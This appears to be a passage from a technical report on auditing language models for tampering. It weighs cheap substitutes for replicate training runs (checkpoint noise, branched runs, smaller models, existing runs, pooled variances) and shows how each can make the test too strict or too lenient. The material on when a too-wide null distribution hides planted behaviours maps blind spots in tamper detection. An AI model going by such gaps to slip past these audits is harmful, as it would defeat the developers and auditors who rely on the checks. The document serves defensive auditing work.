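A developer that cannot afford to train nineteen replicates can estimate run-to-run variation from the checkpoints of a single run, runs that repeat only part of the training, smaller models, runs it has already made, or its records of other behaviours and earlier models. Some of these sources leave out part of the variation between full replicates, which makes the null distribution too narrow, so the auditor flags models that have not been tampered with. Others include differences not caused by chance, which makes the null distribution too wide and can hide tampering.

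### Checkpoint noise

The cheapest substitute needs no extra training. *Signal and Noise* proposes measuring how much a score moves between the last n checkpoints of one run. If the scores are m₁ to mₙ and their average is m̄,

noise = √[ Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ] / m̄

The noise is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. If the last five checkpoints of a model picked the company's product in 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of the pairs, the standard deviation would be 1.6 percentage points and the noise would be 3%.

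To compare this measure with real replicates, the researchers trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated with the noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). A benchmark whose score varies a lot between checkpoints near the end of one run therefore tends to vary a lot between runs too.

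The two kinds of noise can differ in size even when R² is high. If seed noise were always three times checkpoint noise, R² would be 1, but an auditor who used checkpoint noise in place of seed noise would get a prediction interval a third of the proper width. The auditor would first have to estimate the ratio from real replicates. The 20 models were base models scored on standard benchmarks, so the result may not hold for the preferences of a post-trained assistant.

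The researchers averaged each run's last checkpoints before comparing seeds, which removed most of the checkpoint noise. A released model is usually a single checkpoint, so both seed noise and checkpoint noise affect it. If the two were independent and each had a standard deviation of 2 points, released models' scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

Five checkpoints give a rough estimate. In a test on a 7B model, the standard deviation from five checkpoints was within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value at best about half the time. Twenty checkpoints seemed enough for 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages, but the researchers drew those 20 from the same 30 used for the reference value. If scores were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would fall within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

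The more serious problem is that neighbouring checkpoints all lead to the same final model. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias run with its own final checkpoint and with other seeds. After step 10,000, agreement between seeds levelled off while each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising, so the runs were settling on different answers. An auditor could use the last few checkpoints of one run to estimate how stable its answers had become, but not how far another run's final answers would differ.

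The learning rate can make the estimate smaller still. *Straight to Zero* (2025) argues for reducing the learning rate linearly to zero over a training run. The last updates are then tiny, so the last checkpoints are nearly identical no matter how much separate runs differ.

RL may be an exception if the checkpoints are far apart. In Feng and colleagues' main runs, a model's admission rate at step 150 correlated only weakly with its rate at step 300. Given that correlation and the spread at each step, the change within one run would have a standard deviation of roughly 21 points, compared with 26 for the difference between two finished runs. Widely spaced RL checkpoints could therefore show that a behaviour is unstable, although some of the change may be a trend that all runs share.

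Checkpoint noise is most useful for choosing what to test. An auditor with 200 candidate behaviours could drop those whose scores vary widely across the last few checkpoints of a single run, since they will probably vary at least as much between runs. Averaging a model's score over its last several checkpoints also removes some noise, provided the auditor averages the suspect and the replicates in the same way.

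### Repeating one stage or part of one

If an auditor suspects tampering during RL and the developer has kept a checkpoint from just before that stage, repeating RL from the checkpoint with new seeds produces replicates that share the suspect model's earlier training. If nobody interfered with RL, the suspect model and the replicates are exchangeable, and the rank test keeps its 5% false-positive rate. The test cannot detect anything planted before the checkpoint, because every replicate contains it too.

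The null distribution becomes too narrow when the suspect does not descend from the saved model. For example, if the auditor does not trust the developer's stored checkpoints, the developer might repeat SFT and DPO once on vetted data and start all the RL replicates from the result. These replicates differ from one another only through chance in RL, while the suspect also differs from them through chance in SFT and DPO. If half the variance arises before RL, the rank test with 19 replicates would flag about 15% of honest models instead of 5%. The developer would have to repeat SFT and DPO several times as well, because adding replicates from the same starting point would not help.

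The same applies to branching from a saved state in the middle of a stage. Feng and colleagues ran eight restored-state tests, starting from two points in each of four runs, with ten continuations from each point. The table shows the range of outcomes at step 300. The codeword is a neutral phrase that the model had learned to use after failures.

| Run and behaviour | Branches from step 150 | Branches from step 240 |
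|---|---|---|
| Admission of failure, first run | 56–91% | 61–87% |
| Admission of failure, second run | 11–88% | 18–53% |
| Codeword, first run | 64–97% | 67–86% |
| Codeword, second run | 31–93% | 65–91% |

Branching at step 240 gave a narrower range than branching at step 150 in all four runs, with an average width of 27 points instead of 52. The later branch repeats only a fifth of the stage, but it misses much of the variation that the earlier one captures.

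Even the branches from step 150 probably missed much of the run-to-run variation. Their median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 points, whereas 20 complete runs with one of the admission wordings had a standard deviation of 14.1 points. So, very roughly, half the variance may arise before step 150.

The choice of saved state also affects the estimate. In another set of tests, four continuations from one state ended with admission rates between 8% and 62%, and four from another state ended between 70% and 92%. An auditor who had branched only from the first state would have judged every model from the second to be abnormal. With a fixed budget, a few branches from each of several independent runs would give a better estimate of run-to-run variation than many branches from one run.

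Repeating only one training stage misses the variation from the other stages, and the amount missed depends on the behaviour. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) separates pre-training variance from fine-tuning variance in BERT models by fine-tuning each of several pre-training runs more than once. On individual test answers, the variance from fine-tuning was two to eight times the variance from pre-training, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have captured most of the total. However, Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks work on a model depended far more on the pre-training run than on the post-training seed.

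The saving in compute can be large. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, DPO took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70B model. Repeating the 70B run 19 times would take about 23,000 GPU-hours. If the developer had saved a checkpoint of the suspect model after DPO, the auditor could compare it with the checkpoints from the repeated runs and avoid repeating RL. But a planted preference might be weaker in that checkpoint than in the released model, because RL can strengthen it.

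### Replicates of a smaller model

A model with a tenth of the parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to train on the same data. The auditor can use small replicates to estimate the spread of the null distribution but not its centre, because their average behaviour may differ from the large model's. To find the centre, the developer still has to train at least one clean model at full size.

With one such model and a spread of 2 points taken from small replicates, the auditor in the invented case would set the threshold 4.7 points above the clean model. The auditor would then detect the planted six-point shift about 68% of the time, compared with 84% using ten full-size replicates. But if the spread among large models were actually 4 points, the same threshold would flag about one in five models that had no planted shift.

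An error of that size is plausible. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates how much the true error rates of fine-tuned BERT models differ between runs, after removing the noise from a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and about ten times as large, 2.08 points, for BERT-Large.

Model size can also affect the variance from pre-training and fine-tuning in opposite directions. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, the variance from pre-training fell from 0.017 in BERT-Small to 0.007 in BERT-Large, while the variance from fine-tuning rose from 0.036 to 0.043, so the total hardly changed. An auditor who extrapolated only from pre-trained replicates would conclude that larger models are more consistent, which is wrong for fine-tuning, the stage in which an insider is most likely to act.

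Checkpoint noise shows no simple trend with size either. *Signal and Noise* reports it for four OLMo 2 models with about 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% of the average score. On a set of mathematics problems it fell from 25% to 4%, partly because the smallest model solved so few that its average score was close to zero.

Small models help developers choose training data. In *Signal and Noise*, 150-million-parameter models predicted which of two datasets would give the better one-billion-parameter model in 77% of comparisons, using scores averaged over 30 tasks. But this result concerns average scores, and small models can rank two datasets correctly even if their scores don't vary between seeds as much as those of large models.

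Stable loss across seeds in small models is weak evidence that behaviour is also stable. *Straight to Zero* reports very little variation in final loss across five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model, except when a high, constant learning rate caused loss spikes. Replicates with the same loss can still behave differently where the training data do not determine the behaviour.

The model family also matters. Feng and colleagues found large variation in admission of failure in Qwen and OLMo models, but smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi did not show it. A small proxy should therefore share the large model's architecture, data and post-training. Shortening the proxy's post-training may also change the spread. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), results tended to vary more between seeds on tasks with smaller training sets, but the correlation of −0.25 across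 13 tasks is too weak to establish this pattern or to use as a correction.

A developer could test whether extrapolation works for its own models:

1. Train at least ten replicates at each of three small sizes and measure the spread of every behaviour.
2. Fit a trend for each behaviour, and record its prediction for a larger size before training there.
3. Train several replicates at the larger size.
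4. Check how often the observed spreads match the predictions, and whether the misses go mostly one way.

For any one behaviour the check would be weak. Standard deviations estimated from ten runs each have to differ by about a factor of two before the difference is statistically significant, and with only five runs at the larger size, the true spread could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Measuring hundreds of behaviours on the same models would better show how reliable the method is overall. The developer would still be extrapolating if its frontier model were larger than any model in the test. Such a programme makes sense mainly for a developer that expects to use the trend for several generations of models.

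### Runs that developers already have

Developers often train several versions of a model and then select one or average their weights. Using the discarded runs requires no extra training, but they count as replicates only if they share the same training recipe and differ only by chance.

The Tülu 3 team repeated SFT with several seeds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, it compared the best single run with an average of the runs' weights and kept the single run. All the SFT runs can be used to help estimate the spread, but the chosen run is no longer a random draw, and neither is the final model trained from it.

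Kirouane and Petrocheilos reused runs in this way for their Greek models. They report that comparing three seeds required one additional training run, which implies that the other two runs already existed.

Most of the variants in published reports fail the test. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes averaging models from experiments with different data or settings at the SFT, DPO and reward-modelling stages. The SFT runs of the 7B model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) come closer because they all used the final dataset, but their settings still differ.

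*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters each, including one base model and 12 models descended from it. The models differ in their training stages, data, rewards or number of steps, so none is a replicate of another and they do not form a multi-seed suite.

Near-replicates can still give a rough upper limit on run-to-run variation, because their scores vary with both chance and the changes in recipe. For 14 preference-data mixtures listed in *Tulu 3*, the average benchmark score has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the standard deviation of this average from chance alone is probably not much higher. The limit is much less useful when the changes are large. In the same project, six DPO runs with different settings scored between 46.8 and 57.3. Parikh's results suggest that brand preferences would also vary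 a lot between data mixtures.

Some runs repeat a stage just before post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a control model post-trained from a public OLMo 2 checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI produced this checkpoint during mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main pre-training. The checkpoint has the seed 42 and the label "ingredient 3", which suggests that it came from one of several parallel runs intended for merging. If these runs differ only in their seeds, they are replicates of mid-training, and another group could post-train the checkpoint from each one.

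A further difficulty arises when the suspect is an average of several runs, often called a model soup. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) examines such averages in a small model that makes decisions rather than holding conversations. Two seeds of one recipe disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, but the average of two seeds differed from each of them on only 5.2%. The average was not measurably more accurate.

A soup therefore lies between its members, and soups should vary less than single runs. If averaging weights worked like averaging scores, soups of four seeds would have half the spread of single runs, and single-run replicates would give a null distribution twice as wide as it should be. The fair comparison is with other soups, but 19 soups of four runs each would take 76 runs.

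Averaging checkpoints from one run removes little of the variation between runs. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, describes merging three models from different phases of the same preference-training run. These models share one history, so they are not replicates. A replicate of the merged model would require a complete new run, merged at the same three phases.

### Pooling estimates of the spread

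With three to five replicates, much of the width of the prediction interval comes from not knowing the standard deviation. The auditor can improve that estimate by borrowing from earlier models whose replicates answered the same questions. If model i has nᵢ replicates with standard deviation sᵢ, the pooled variance is

s² = Σ (nᵢ − 1) sᵢ² / Σ (nᵢ − 1)

The t distribution then has Σ (nᵢ − 1) degrees of freedom instead of only those from the current model.

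Suppose three clean replicates in the invented case average 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On their own, they give a 95% prediction interval of 52 ± 9.9 points, and the suspect's 58% is well inside it. The developer also has results from four earlier models, with three replicates each and standard deviations of 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5 points. Pooling all five models gives a standard deviation of 2.03 and ten degrees of freedom:

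52 ± 2.23 × 2.03 × √(1 + 1/3) = 52 ± 5.2 points

The interval now runs from 46.8% to 57.2%, so the suspect model falls outside it, even though the developer trained only three new models. The average still comes from those three alone. Even knowing the standard deviation exactly would narrow the interval only to about ±4.6 points.

The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and that all five models have the same underlying spread. If the current recipe produced a spread of 4 points while the earlier ones produced 2, the pooled interval would wrongly flag roughly 20% of models whose behaviour had not changed. A new RL method or a change in the penalty for drifting from the starting model could cause such a difference, and three replicates are too few to detect it reliably.

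Pooling across behaviours is riskier. Feng and colleagues trained 20 runs for each of four phrases that the model was meant to use after a failure. The standard deviation across runs was 8.8 points for one neutral phrase, 17.2 for another, and 14.1 and 22.9 for two admissions with almost the same meaning. If changing the wording can change the standard deviation this much, an auditor has little reason to assume that a brand preference varies as much between runs as a refusal rate does.

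A compromise is to move each behaviour's own estimate part of the way towards a typical value for similar behaviours:

adjusted s² = (d₀ s₀² + d s²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the behaviour's own variance, with d degrees of freedom, and s₀² is the typical variance. The weight d₀ is large when the behaviours seem to have similar spreads and small otherwise. Suppose the brand preference has a standard deviation of 2 points across three replicates, similar preferences typically have a standard deviation of 3 points, and d₀ is 4. The adjusted standard deviation is then 2.7 points and the interval is 52 ± 7.7 points, so the suspect would pass.

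This method assumes that the audited behaviour has a typical spread for its group. If its spread is unusually large, its interval will still be too narrow. The auditor should also group behaviours with similar average rates, because a rate near 0% or 100% has less room to vary.

Measuring two hundred behaviours on the same three models does not give two hundred independent estimates of run-to-run variation. One failed run among the three could inflate many of the estimates at once. If failures are rare and none of the three runs failed, all the estimates could be too small. Results from earlier models are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from separate training runs.

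### Cost and direction of error

| Substitute | Additional training | Likely error in the null distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoints of one run | None | Too narrow, because it misses other end points |
| Branches from a saved state | The rest of the stage, for each branch | None for later tampering if the suspect came from the same state; otherwise too narrow |
| Repeats of one stage | That stage, for each repeat | None for tampering in that stage if the suspect had the same starting model; otherwise too narrow |
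| Smaller models | About a tenth of a full replicate each, at a tenth of the size, plus one clean model at full size | Unknown direction |
| Existing runs that differ only in seed | None | Small if the developer kept every run; too wide if the suspect is a soup |
| Existing runs with different data or settings | None | Too wide |
| Pooled estimates | Three to five full replicates | Too narrow if the suspect's recipe or behaviour varies more than the others; too wide if it varies less |
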